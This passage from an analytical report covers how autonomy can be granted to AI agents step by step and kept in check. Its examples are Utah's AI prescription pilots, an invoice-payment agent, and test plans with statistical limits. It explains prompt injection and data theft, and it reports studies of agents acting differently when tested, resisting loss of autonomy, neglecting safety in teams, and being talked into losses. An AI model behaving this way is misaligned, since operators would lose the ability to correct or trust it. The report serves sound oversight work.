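These figures are demanding. Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests, whereas Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would produce about 22. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of passing the first test and would almost certainly fail the second. The comparison with Doctronic is inexact, because Legion handles a narrower set of drugs and the companies may count disagreements differently, but it shows how much it matters whether the parties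 write down a number.

In October 2026, Utah went further and approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI will write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. Nolla can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact only if the physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the system has missed no "hard stops" (conditions that must end the automated process, such as pregnancy) in hundreds of cases.

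Counting missed hard stops separately is an improvement because an overall agreement rate counts a harmless difference of opinion as much as a dangerous mistake. A company could reach 95% agreement with a few serious errors among the other 5%. Nolla's plan also provides for reducing autonomy. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every prescription.

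Starting a treatment is a bigger step than renewing one, because nobody has seen how the patient responds to the drug. Utah handled this step through a new agreement with a different company, Nolla, rather than by widening Doctronic's plan. It limited Nolla to creams and similar treatments for adults with milder acne, and ruled out isotretinoin, a stronger acne drug that can cause birth defects. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, notes that the three pilots approved that month could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

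Utah's program as a whole can still drift toward more autonomy, because each agreement may look like a modest extension of the one before. The state approved initial prescriptions nine months after the first renewals began, with little published evidence about renewals without prior review. Its safeguard is to require more evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo, but officials have to apply that rule afresh to each proposal.

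### Federal plans for clinical agents

Utah can suspend only its own rules, so Doctronic remains subject to federal law, and the agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any required federal permits. Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts told ABC News that the AI falls under the FDA's authority, because the agency is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions. The executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

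The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This lets the pilot continue, but it is not an authorization or a finding that the system is safe and effective. The FDA could change its position if the system harmed someone or spread to other states.

The FDA may face a more direct decision because of ADVOCATE, a federal research program started by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) to build AI agents that help manage heart disease. The program aims to obtain FDA authorization for an agent that deals with patients, and to develop a second AI system that supervises such agents. If the FDA authorized an agent to adjust medicines, for example, that ability would be part of the approved baseline, as the automatic adjustments are in the shoulder ultrasound. The FDA would still have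 to decide whether a change control plan could widen that ability later.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly of agents for medical imaging, defines three levels of autonomy. At the first level, an agent makes suggestions under a clinician's direct control. At the second, it plans tasks and uses tools, and a clinician reviews the results before anyone acts on them. At the third, it completes whole clinical workflows and calls a person only for exceptions. The survey concludes that no current system fully reaches the third level. Doctronic's final phase would come close to it for one narrow task.

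Utah's slides outline a possible division of work modeled on how doctors qualify. The FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, a state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would enforce standards afterward. The state presented this as one of several hypotheses for the board to assess. One advantage is that a federal review would come before the gradual increase in autonomy. Doctronic's pilot has no such review.

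### Why Utah could agree to a plan

Utah's office had clear legal power to suspend state rules while a company tried something new, whereas the FDA normally keeps planned changes within a device's approved use. But Utah's permission is temporary. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, and only the legislature or the relevant agency can change the rule permanently. Utah can also withdraw its permission at any time and for any reason, which makes a mistaken approval easier to correct.

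The treatments also differ. Doctronic renews drugs that a patient already takes, so a physician who finds an error the next day can often still call the patient or the pharmacy. An insulin pump may give a harmful dose while its user is asleep. Checking afterward is therefore a reasonable safeguard for many renewals but almost useless for a single insulin dose. Even for renewals, it becomes less useful in the third phase, when physicians would never look at 90–95% of them.

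The largest difference is in the evidence gathered before each step. Volunteers in the insulin trials used pumps that actually controlled their doses, so the FDA could see how the new level of autonomy worked before approving it for everyone. Doctronic's first phase, in which physicians still make the final decision, shows how often they agree with the AI. Phase two would be the first test of the AI prescribing without prior approval, and its participants would be ordinary patients. Having physicians check all those renewals afterward would make it a useful test if the state decides beforehand how many bad renewals would send the system back to phase one.

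## How could cumulative autonomy be measured for an AI agent?

A company can't limit cumulative autonomy until it decides what to count. The invoice company counted the payments that a clerk still released, and that number did not change when the agent took over the supplier register. A company could instead track ordered levels of autonomy, a list of what the agent may do, or measurements of how people use the agent.

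### Ordered levels

Most autonomy scales describe the role left for a person. On the five-level scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, the user starts as an operator who directs the work and ends as an observer who can do little except shut the agent down. *Separating Capability from Permission*, written at ExxonMobil, has one scale for what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and another for what it is permitted to do (A1 to A5). At A1, the agent performs a single task when a person calls it, and at A2, it only advises. At A3, it acts, but a person approves its actions or the company can reverse or contain them. At A4, people set goals and limits in advance and approve no individual actions. At A5, they set only policies.

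An agent's capability limits the autonomy level it can be allowed, and reviewers then lower that level until they find the risk acceptable. One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but the company runs it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells and could act at A3, but the company only lets it give advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

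Autonomy levels make it easy to compare an agent with a fixed baseline. If reviewers approved an agent at A2 and it now works at A4, it has moved two levels, however many small steps the company took.

But each level is broad. The invoice agent starts at A2. Once it pays small recurring bills by itself, reviewers might place it at A3 if they accept the clerk's morning list as a way of containing mistakes, or at A4 if they don't. Either way, it could stay at that level while its payment limit rose from $200 to $20,000. The company could set numerical limits within each level, but it would still have to decide what to count.

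A single product can also span several autonomy levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 products, gives the example of ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" at levels 3 to 5. Reviewers therefore need to rate particular uses of a product rather than the product as a whole.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), also proposes checking whether an agent's assigned level matches how it operates in practice. At the draft's tier T2, a person approves every material action, and at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. Approval logs would be used to tell the two apart. An agent is at T2 if reviewers take time over its proposals and sometimes edit or reject them, but it is at T3 if they accept everything by reflex, regardless of its settings. By that test, the invoice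 agent may have changed tier at the first step, when the clerk began releasing payments from a summary list.

### Lists of permissions

A list of permissions is more exact than an autonomy level, and a company can compare two versions line by line before a change takes effect. Hsu and colleagues sort an agent's possible actions into 12 classes, largely by how hard they are to reverse. Reading and drafting are among the safest. Moving money is irreversible, and changing access rights or creating further agents can expand what the agent can do. Each agent's record lists the classes that agent may and may not use.

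The number of entries on such a list is a poor measure of autonomy, because one entry can permit almost any action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do nearly everything the user can do, even though the rule looks like a single narrow permission.

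A list of tools also leaves out supervision. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's tools determine which actions are possible, while its autonomy depends on how people configure the system. Among the 177,436 publicly available agent tools Stein examined, those that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Download figures do not measure how often agents called the tools or whether anyone approved the results, but they do suggest that developers are shifting towards agents that take actions rather than only read information.

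### Measurements of use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sources of data. For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see when people stepped in. For agents that other companies had built on its models, it could see only individual tool calls. It sampled 998,481 of these calls and used its own model, Claude, to rate each one for risk and autonomy and judge whether a person was involved.

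| Measure | What Anthropic found | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time an agent works before stopping | The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026 | A faster model does the same work in less time |
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% for newer users and over 40% for those with 750 sessions | Users may be supervising in another way |
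| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% for new users and 9% for experienced ones | Experienced users may attempt harder tasks |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 73% | Claude sometimes saw involvement where there was none |
| Actions that seem irreversible | 0.8% | A few actions could cause most of the harm |

The agent's longest running times grew smoothly rather than jumping when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that experienced users were probably trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work. Autonomy in practice can therefore rise without a formal decision to raise it.

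The two middle rows of user behavior show that tracking only one number can mislead. Experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had stopped checking each action and started watching for problems. A company would conclude that oversight had weakened if it tracked only automatic approvals, but might conclude that oversight had strengthened if it tracked only interruptions. Running time would be a poor measure for the invoice company because its agent can send $20,000 in seconds.

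Counting approvals is no safer if people approve without looking. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission requests. It then ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making a case for its checker. Even so, a company that counts every approved payment as checked could greatly overstate how many payments people actually check.

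Hsu and colleagues suggest testing the reviewers directly. The company would occasionally plant harmless but wrong proposals, block them before they took effect, and record how many the reviewers caught.

Changes in workload can distort all these measurements. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) avoids this by using a set of test tasks. It measures how often a person has to intervene in the tasks the agent completes, and the share of tasks the agent completes with no more than a given number of interventions. The invoice company could run the same 200 stored invoices through the approved version and the current one and compare the counts. But a stop over a $50 invoice would count as much as a stop over a $20,000 one, so the company would also need to track the invoice amounts.

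### A record for the invoice agent

Suppose the agent now pays invoices of up to $2,000 from suppliers the company has worked with for at least a year, and the company wants it to pay every supplier on the register. The company's risk staff track five dimensions, with looser limits than the 250-payment threshold in the opening example. All the figures are invented.

| Dimension | Approved baseline | Now | After the proposed change | Most that one change may add | Limit on the total |
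|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments without a person's release, per 1,000 | 0 | 550 | 770 | 250 | 800 |
| Money paid without a person's release, per month | $0 | $295,000 | $471,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Largest payment the agent can make alone | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Longest wait before a person sees a payment | None | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 3 days |
| Parts of the supplier register the agent can edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

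The proposed change adds 220 payments and $176,000 a month. Both figures are within the allowance for a single change, and the other three dimensions stay the same, so the change passes every comparison with the last version. The earlier increases of $15,000, $60,000 and $220,000 passed in the same way. But this one would bring the total increase to $471,000 a month, above the $400,000 limit, so the company must either go back to the risk staff or propose an increase of no more than $105,000 a month.

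The company can work out the fourth column before it changes anything, by applying the new rule to last month's invoices. It should also keep measuring afterward. If business grew by 40%, the agent would pay $413,000 a month under its present rules, and the company would exceed the limit without taking an autonomy step. A review would make sense then, because the risk staff approved a certain amount of exposure.

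In the bottom row, any control of the register would exceed the limit immediately, whether the company compared the agent with the last version or the baseline. The nuclear rules similarly have a separate trigger for a new kind of accident. The company doesn't have to decide how many dollars of payments a change of bank details is worth.

Averaging the rows would hide a breached limit. After the proposed change, the agent would use 96%, 118%, 40% and 33% of the four numerical limits, for an average of 72%, even though it would exceed one of them. Hsu and colleagues also reject a combined score and set minimum results that an agent cannot offset by doing well elsewhere.

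The record should also show how the agent's limits have changed over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends recording each expansion of those limits as a decision by a named person. A later reviewer could then ask who accepted each increase and why. Setting the limits still takes judgment, however carefully the company measures the agent against them.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

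Separate limits work poorly when one dimension makes another more dangerous. At $400,000 a month, the agent pays about $19,000 per working day, so the company might lose roughly that much on an ordinary day before the clerk reads the morning list. If the company also used the full three days' delay it is allowed, the possible loss would rise to about $57,000, even though neither row exceeded its limit.

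The best-known example for AI agents is the combination of three permissions that Willison (2025) warns against in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send information out. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in a document. An attacker can therefore write a message that tells the agent to collect private data and send it to the attacker, a technique known as prompt injection. This particular theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three permissions.

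The invoice agent already reads documents from outsiders and can see suppliers' bank details. Suppose the company now lets it email suppliers about missing order numbers. This adds one modest entry to the list of permissions and leaves the payment figures unchanged, but the agent now has all three permissions. Adding up a risk score for each permission would miss most of the increase in risk.

The company can limit combinations of permissions. For example, it could allow an agent with access to both bank details and outside documents to send only fixed messages to addresses already on file. In June 2026, Willison welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts outgoing network requests for a similar reason (*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). The setting makes ChatGPT less useful, and hidden instructions can still make its answers wrong.

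It is also hard to write a rule for a combination of permissions that nobody has thought of. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Reviewers can check how a new permission combines with the most dangerous existing permissions, but they will not check every combination.

Better defenses might eventually make such rules less necessary. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic tried 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each against three recent Claude models using the automatic checker, and all failed. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and gives the example of an agent that follows ordinary-looking setup instructions and installs a software package that steals data. Until such attacks reliably fail, the company has good reason to keep its limits on combinations.

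### Splitting the work among several agents

A company can also create a dangerous combination by dividing permissions among agents. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Together, the agents can do something that none of them has permission to do alone.

Dividing work among agents can make a system less safe even if they all use the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, on identical jobs. In one job, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both goals for the patients in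 the study, so the results showed which goal the agents would sacrifice.

| Claude model | Sepsis cases caught by the team's software, compared with the single agent's |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points fewer |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points fewer |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points fewer |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points fewer |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point fewer |

The coders tended to stick to their own parts of the job. Teams were less likely to test the whole system, and less likely to try to fix a danger to patients when they found one. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these differences account for 84% of the gap. They call the cause diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else.

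A second task was to build a news recommender that limited misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that works well in a team on one task will also do so on another.

The study is good evidence that individually acceptable agents can form a less safe system. A record listing each agent's model and permissions would not have revealed the problem. However, the study tested only Claude models and used goals that forced a sacrifice. Ordinary invoice work may not produce such large gaps.

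Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written safety specification. This brought the teams back to about the single agent's level on the sepsis task, but closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

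The equivalent for a cumulative record is to measure the whole system. ExxonMobil did this with its data-repair system, which rated C4 even though each of its agents rated C3. The invoice company could keep one record for all the agents involved in a payment and repeat its tests whenever it reorganized them. It would still have to decide where the system ends, especially once suppliers use their own agents to send invoices and answer queries.

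### Records held by different companies

The model's supplier, the company that deploys the agent and the user may each see only part of the agent's autonomy. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from another company's agent into one session, and it cannot see whether somebody checks the results later. The invoice company knows about the clerk's check but may not know that the model's supplier has changed something. Users can add their own permission rules. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 12 of the 30 products gave users no way to monitor their usage, or only warned them when they reached a usage limit.

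A supplier can also increase an agent's autonomy for its customers by changing a default. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so most actions no longer waited for a person. Customers who had fixed their own default kept it, and administrators could switch the new mode off. The change may well have improved safety, given how poorly people did in Anthropic's experiment, but a customer that recorded only its own decisions would have missed it.

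Hsu and colleagues would attach the record to the deployed agent and make a named person at the deploying company responsible for it. The record would cover the model, the software around it, its tools, its access rights and the period when that setup was in use. The person responsible would still depend on suppliers and users to report their changes. Reid and colleagues add that an organization can no longer control the whole system once its agents deal with those of other organizations. A single company may then be unable to complete the record.

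### A better model with the same permissions

If the invoice company replaced its model, none of the five rows would change, even if the new model made different mistakes. Sun and colleagues cite a model swap that sharply raised an agent's false positives. More capable models can also do more with broad permissions. A weak agent with a web browser may only look up addresses, while a stronger one could open accounts and place orders. In Stein's data, tools for such unrestricted settings made up 45% of downloads.

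An agent's behavior can also drift while the model stays the same. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock, until the business went broke. Some agents also save new skills and procedures as they work. Each addition can pass its own check while together they widen the agent's scope or authority, which *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls "selection-induced boundary drift".

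Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose two safeguards that the user fixes when authorizing an agent. The first is a ceiling, B, on the effects the agent may have. At any later time t, the agent's active authority is

Pₜ = Pₜ(proposed) ∩ B

which means that it may do only those proposed things that are also within the ceiling. Good results can increase the agent's authority up to B, but only the user can raise B itself. The second safeguard is a list of changes that the authorization survives. If the company makes any other change, such as switching to a different model, the authorization lapses until somebody renews it, even if the permissions are the same as before.

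Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its effects beyond the user's ceiling if a separate monitor, which the agent cannot tamper with, checks every relevant action and judges its possible effects correctly. The invoice company could meet these conditions fairly easily for a payment limit, because its bank can refuse any transfer above $2,000. A monitor that could tell whether an invoice was genuine would be much harder to build, and a worse model might approve many false invoices for $1,900 each without reaching the ceiling.

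The second safeguard is meant to catch that problem by requiring the company to examine the new model first. The company could run the old and new models on the same stored invoices, including forged ones, and add the results to the record as a sixth dimension. But suppliers replace models often, and a company that had to renew its authorization each time would be tempted to put model upgrades on the list of changes that need no renewal. Good results on stored forgeries also don't show how the new model would handle a kind of fraud the company has never seen.

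## What would a predetermined plan for agent autonomy contain, and where could it fail?

Like a device maker's plan, a predetermined plan for the invoice agent would list each change with its test and required result. It would also need limits that stay in force however good the test results are.

### A specimen plan

The plan below is illustrative, and all its figures are invented. It starts from the version that the risk staff approved. Its three steps are changes that the company in the opening example made without review.

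| | Step A | Step B | Step C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission change | The agent pays recurring bills of up to $200 | The agent also pays any invoice of up to $500 from suppliers of at least a year's standing | The limit for those suppliers rises to $2,000 |
| Payments this adds per month | 150, worth $15,000 | 200, worth $60,000 | 200, worth $220,000 |
| Test protocol | Shadow test on these bills | Shadow test on these invoices | Shadow test on these invoices |
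| Acceptance criteria | No mistakes in 300 real cases or 60 forgeries | No mistakes in 600 real cases or 150 forgeries | No mistakes in 3,000 real cases or 300 forgeries |
| Monitoring | An auditor fully checks 30 of these payments a month | An auditor fully checks 50 a month | An auditor fully checks 100 a month |
| Rollback trigger | Two wrong payments found in any three months | Two wrong payments found in any three months | One wrong payment found |

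In the shadow test, the agent marks each invoice "pay" or "refer to the clerk", and the software locks the answer. The clerk then checks the invoice without seeing that answer, and a second employee settles any disagreement. A real invoice counts as a case only if the agent chose to pay it. That choice is a mistake if the invoice was a duplicate, the company did not owe the money, or the amount or account was wrong. The company also mixes in forged invoices that cannot lead to a transfer, and the agent must refer every one. The first mistake ends the test, and the risk staff decide whether to allow another attempt.

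If the agent passes, a named manager may put the step into effect. For the first month, the bank waits two days before sending each payment that the step added, and the auditor checks all of them during the wait. The monthly samples start after that first month. If a rollback trigger is met, those payments return to the clerk, and the bank cancels any that are still waiting to go out.

The agent may not pass the following outer limits without fresh approval from the risk staff, whatever its results:

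- no single payment above $2,000, which the bank enforces;
- no more than $400,000 a month in total;
- no adding suppliers or changing their bank details;
- no payment to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past 60 days;
- no payment that the clerk does not see on a list by the next working day.

The acceptance criteria get stricter with each step because mistakes cost more. The average payment is $100 in step A, $300 in step B and $1,100 in step C. The risk staff decided to tolerate failure rates of up to 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. At those limits, the expected losses would be about $150, $300 and $220 a month.

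### What a clean record can prove

The numbers of real cases in the plan come from a short calculation. If the agent makes a mistake in a proportion p of cases, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants n to be large enough that an agent at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. So 300 clean cases support a limit of 1%, 600 support 0.5% and 3,000 support 0.1%. The exact figure for 1% is 299, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also gives for tests of AI systems.

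Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three and, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, a count of zero invoice errors depends on how thoroughly someone checked the invoices.

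A short record of clean approvals is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticize the common rule of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, because ten clean cases cannot exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Ten cases are too few to tell a good agent from one that fails a quarter of the time, although the figure is not an estimate of the chance that the next action will fail.

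The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Recurring bills fit the independence assumption poorly. If the 300 bills in step A come from 15 suppliers that send nearly the same bill every month, the test may reveal little more than 15 separate cases would. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in AI developers' published results. For example, one came from repeated runs of a single task, and another counted tasks that the model had attempted 30 times each. A reader cannot use either number in the formula as a count of independent cases.

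A company can also defeat the calculation by repeating the test until the agent passes. Taneja and Weber would restart the count after each rejected action until the agent achieves an unbroken run. For a tolerated failure rate of 5%, the agent needs 59 clean approvals in a row, and they calculate that an agent failing at exactly that rate would take 392 approvals on average. They present this as a drawback of the rule, but an agent that fails more often than the limit allows will also pass eventually if the company keeps restarting the count. The specimen plan therefore ends a test at the first mistake. The risk staff could also set a single lifetime error budget for all attempts.

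Even without retries, each of the three steps has a 5% chance of approving an agent that is exactly at its limit, so the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 14%. To keep that overall chance to 5%, the company would need about 410, 820 and 4,100 clean cases at the three steps.

Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good agents. An agent that makes mistakes in 0.3% of step B cases is within the 0.5% limit, but has about a one-in-six chance of getting through 600 cases without a mistake. The plan could allow one mistake if it required about 950 cases instead. The risk staff would have to choose that version before the test, because otherwise the company could extend any test the agent failed.

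Developers who correct mistakes as they find them may prefer a different stopping rule. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes one in which testers keep updating an upper estimate of the chance of a failure they have not seen before, and stop when it falls below a threshold. The basic version also assumes that cases are independent and come from a source that does not change.

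### Steps that counting cannot justify

At this company, step A would need two months of clean cases, step B three months and step C 15 months. To show by counting that a failure happens no more than once in a given period, the company has to watch about three such periods pass without one. Step C allows one wrong payment every five months, so its test takes 15 months. Handling more invoices does not shorten the test, because the company then needs a lower failure rate per invoice to keep the same number of failures per month.

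Suppose the company wants to raise the limit to $20,000. In the opening example, this adds 200 invoices a month with an average value of $7,000. To keep the expected loss at $220 a month, the agent could make no more than one wrong payment about every 32 months. The test would need about 19,000 clean cases, which would take eight years to collect.

Control of the supplier register would take longer to justify. Say suppliers change their bank details ten times a month and a successful fraud costs $50,000. If the company can accept one such fraud in ten years, it needs to see 3,600 changes without a fraud, which would take 30 years. Fraudsters would probably change their methods in that time.

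*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. The report concluded that test-driving alone could not prove this before release. It could demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and ordinary crashes, because those happen more often.

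There are ways around the problem, but each introduces a new assumption. Many companies could pool their results, if their invoices and controls were similar enough. A developer could generate thousands of forged invoices to test the agent, if real fraudsters used the same tricks. The most dependable approach is to limit the harm from a failure. If a person phones the supplier before any new bank details take effect, the company no longer needs 30 years of evidence that the agent can spot a false request.

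A failure rate per case can also understate the danger from somebody who keeps trying. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a harmful task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten trials at each stage. If every failure in actual use sends the agent back to the start, these results support a 1% limit on its chance of completing the task for at least 169 attempts at individual stages, but for only ten if it keeps its progress. A fraudster who has got a false supplier onto the register also keeps that progress, and can send invoices until one succeeds.

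### Published proposals

*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, May 2026) proposes graduated permissions that work like a traffic light. An agent may take green actions, such as sorting support tickets, by itself. It may take yellow actions only within set limits, and otherwise it can only propose them. One yellow example, scheduling supplier payments under limits on the amount and the supplier's identity, is close to the specimen plan. Red actions, which normally need a person's authorization, include changing a company's core business records. Those records would usually include suppliers' bank details.

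Taneja and Weber also list 13 classes of action, out of 33, that never become automatic, including deleting a repository and changing access rights, because "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". The specimen plan is less strict, since it lets the agent make small bank transfers even though they are hard to recover. That seems reasonable when the company can afford to lose the money.

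*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes how an agent could earn autonomy separately for each skill. Weber and Taneja work for a company that makes such controls. Promotion requires evidence and a recorded human authorization, but demotion is automatic. The evidence includes a rate of human corrections that is below a set limit and lower than it was three test periods earlier. Taken literally, the second condition would block an agent that never needed correcting. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, with required evidence for each level above the first. An agent would automatically lose a level if, for example, a model upgrade made its results worse.

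*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) goes further by recalculating an agent's authority whenever the evidence behind it stops applying. Authority can rise again later, but never above a ceiling that the user has set. In a simulation, a trading agent could place live orders of up to $10,000, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the agent lost its live authority and could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000. It regained its previous authority when the market returned to those conditions.

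The invoice company could use this idea to respond to changes outside the agent. If a wave of fraud hit similar companies, the agent could go back to step A before it made any mistakes. But someone would still have to choose how far to cut its authority. When Shajari applied a more risk-tolerant policy to the same evidence, the trading agent kept its live authority with a limit of $5,000.

A poorly designed rollback trigger can leave an agent with too much authority. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rule that assigns one of six levels of authority based on a combined score for trust, stability and risk. The agent moves up one level after three good readings in a row, and loses authority immediately if its score falls by more than 0.10 between two readings. When its performance declined gradually, the agent had more authority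 than its score supported for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals of poor performance, compared with 0.8 intervals when the same decline was sudden. A slower rule, which reduced authority only after three low readings, left the agent with too much authority for about ten intervals.

The trigger failed because it compared each version only with the last one. The specimen plan instead compares the number of wrong payments with a fixed limit, so a slow decline has the same effect as a fast one once the auditor finds the mistakes.

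The tests of these proposals leave an important gap:

| Proposal | What the researchers tested | Did a working agent gain new authority by passing a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydari and colleagues | No test reported | No |
| Weber and Taneja | The quality of an AI system's answers to 40–60 prompts per version, as judged by another model | No |
| Taneja and Weber | Whether a gate stopped forbidden commands; it stopped them in all 23 cases where an agent tried one | No |
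| Shajari | Cutting and restoring authority in simulated trading | No, the agent only regained authority it had lost |
| Shihab and colleagues | Raising and lowering authority over 100 simulated histories | No, the simulated levels had no actual permissions attached |

These researchers have shown that software can enforce a limit and reduce authority in a controlled setting, but not that an agent promoted under such a plan goes on to work safely. The Utah prescription pilot comes closer to testing this, but in July 2026 doctors were still checking every order.

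### Objections to approving autonomy in advance

The evidence for removing a reviewer usually comes from a period when the reviewer was still there, as in the opening example. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their method has this weakness, because it counts only actions that a person approved. They know of no way to correct for it from the approval records alone.

The shadow test removes part of the problem because it counts every invoice the agent chose to pay, including those the clerk would have stopped. It cannot show how suppliers will behave when they learn that nobody checks invoices under $2,000. The month of delayed payments helps a little because the agent then makes real decisions that the company can still cancel, but a patient fraudster could wait until the month is over.

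An agent may also act differently when it recognizes a test. Shajari points out that genuine, up-to-date results could then make the agent look better than it is, and says that continuous authorization does not yet account for this. The specimen plan mostly uses real invoices that arrive in the usual way, so the agent has few clues that it is being tested. The company should also make sure the payment software gives the same responses during the test as afterward. The forged invoices are easier to recognize, especially if one person writes them all. The outer limits matter most here, because the bank will refuse a $20,000 transfer whether or not the agent recognizes the test.

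The model may change before the test is finished. Step C needs 15 months of clean cases, and few companies will run the same model for that long. Hydari and colleagues warn that instructions that worked reliably before a supplier's update may not work afterward. The company could run the new model on its 3,000 stored invoices in a day, but reused cases are weaker evidence than new ones. Adding 300 new cases would give it fresh evidence for a limit of 1%, not 0.1%. Step C may therefore be unreachable at this company unless the risk staff accept stored cases as most of the evidence, and it is better to find that out while writing the plan than after promising the savings.

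Those savings can also lead managers to treat the plan as a promise that the agent will get more autonomy. Once they have budgeted for step C, they see a failed test as a delay to overcome, and they may press for another attempt or a narrower definition of a mistake. The plan should therefore state that passing a test permits a step but does not require it. It should also have an expiry date, and the people who judge the results should not be responsible for the savings.

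An agent might resist losing its autonomy too. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a way to test this. An AI agent at a law firm has permission to decide which documents are confidential without a person's approval. Another model, playing a junior partner, presses it to accept human sign-off again, and the agent is scored from 1 to 10 on how hard it tries to keep its autonomy. The invoice company could include a similar check in a rollback drill. It should also make sure a rollback works without the agent's cooperation.

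Rollback depends on people as well as software. If a full check takes five minutes, the clerk spends about 83 hours a month checking 1,000 invoices. After step C, the agent handles 550 invoices, which frees about 46 hours. If the company assigns the clerk other work in those hours and then has to roll back, invoices will pile up or the clerk will start skimming them. Managers would then have a strong reason to ignore the rollback trigger.

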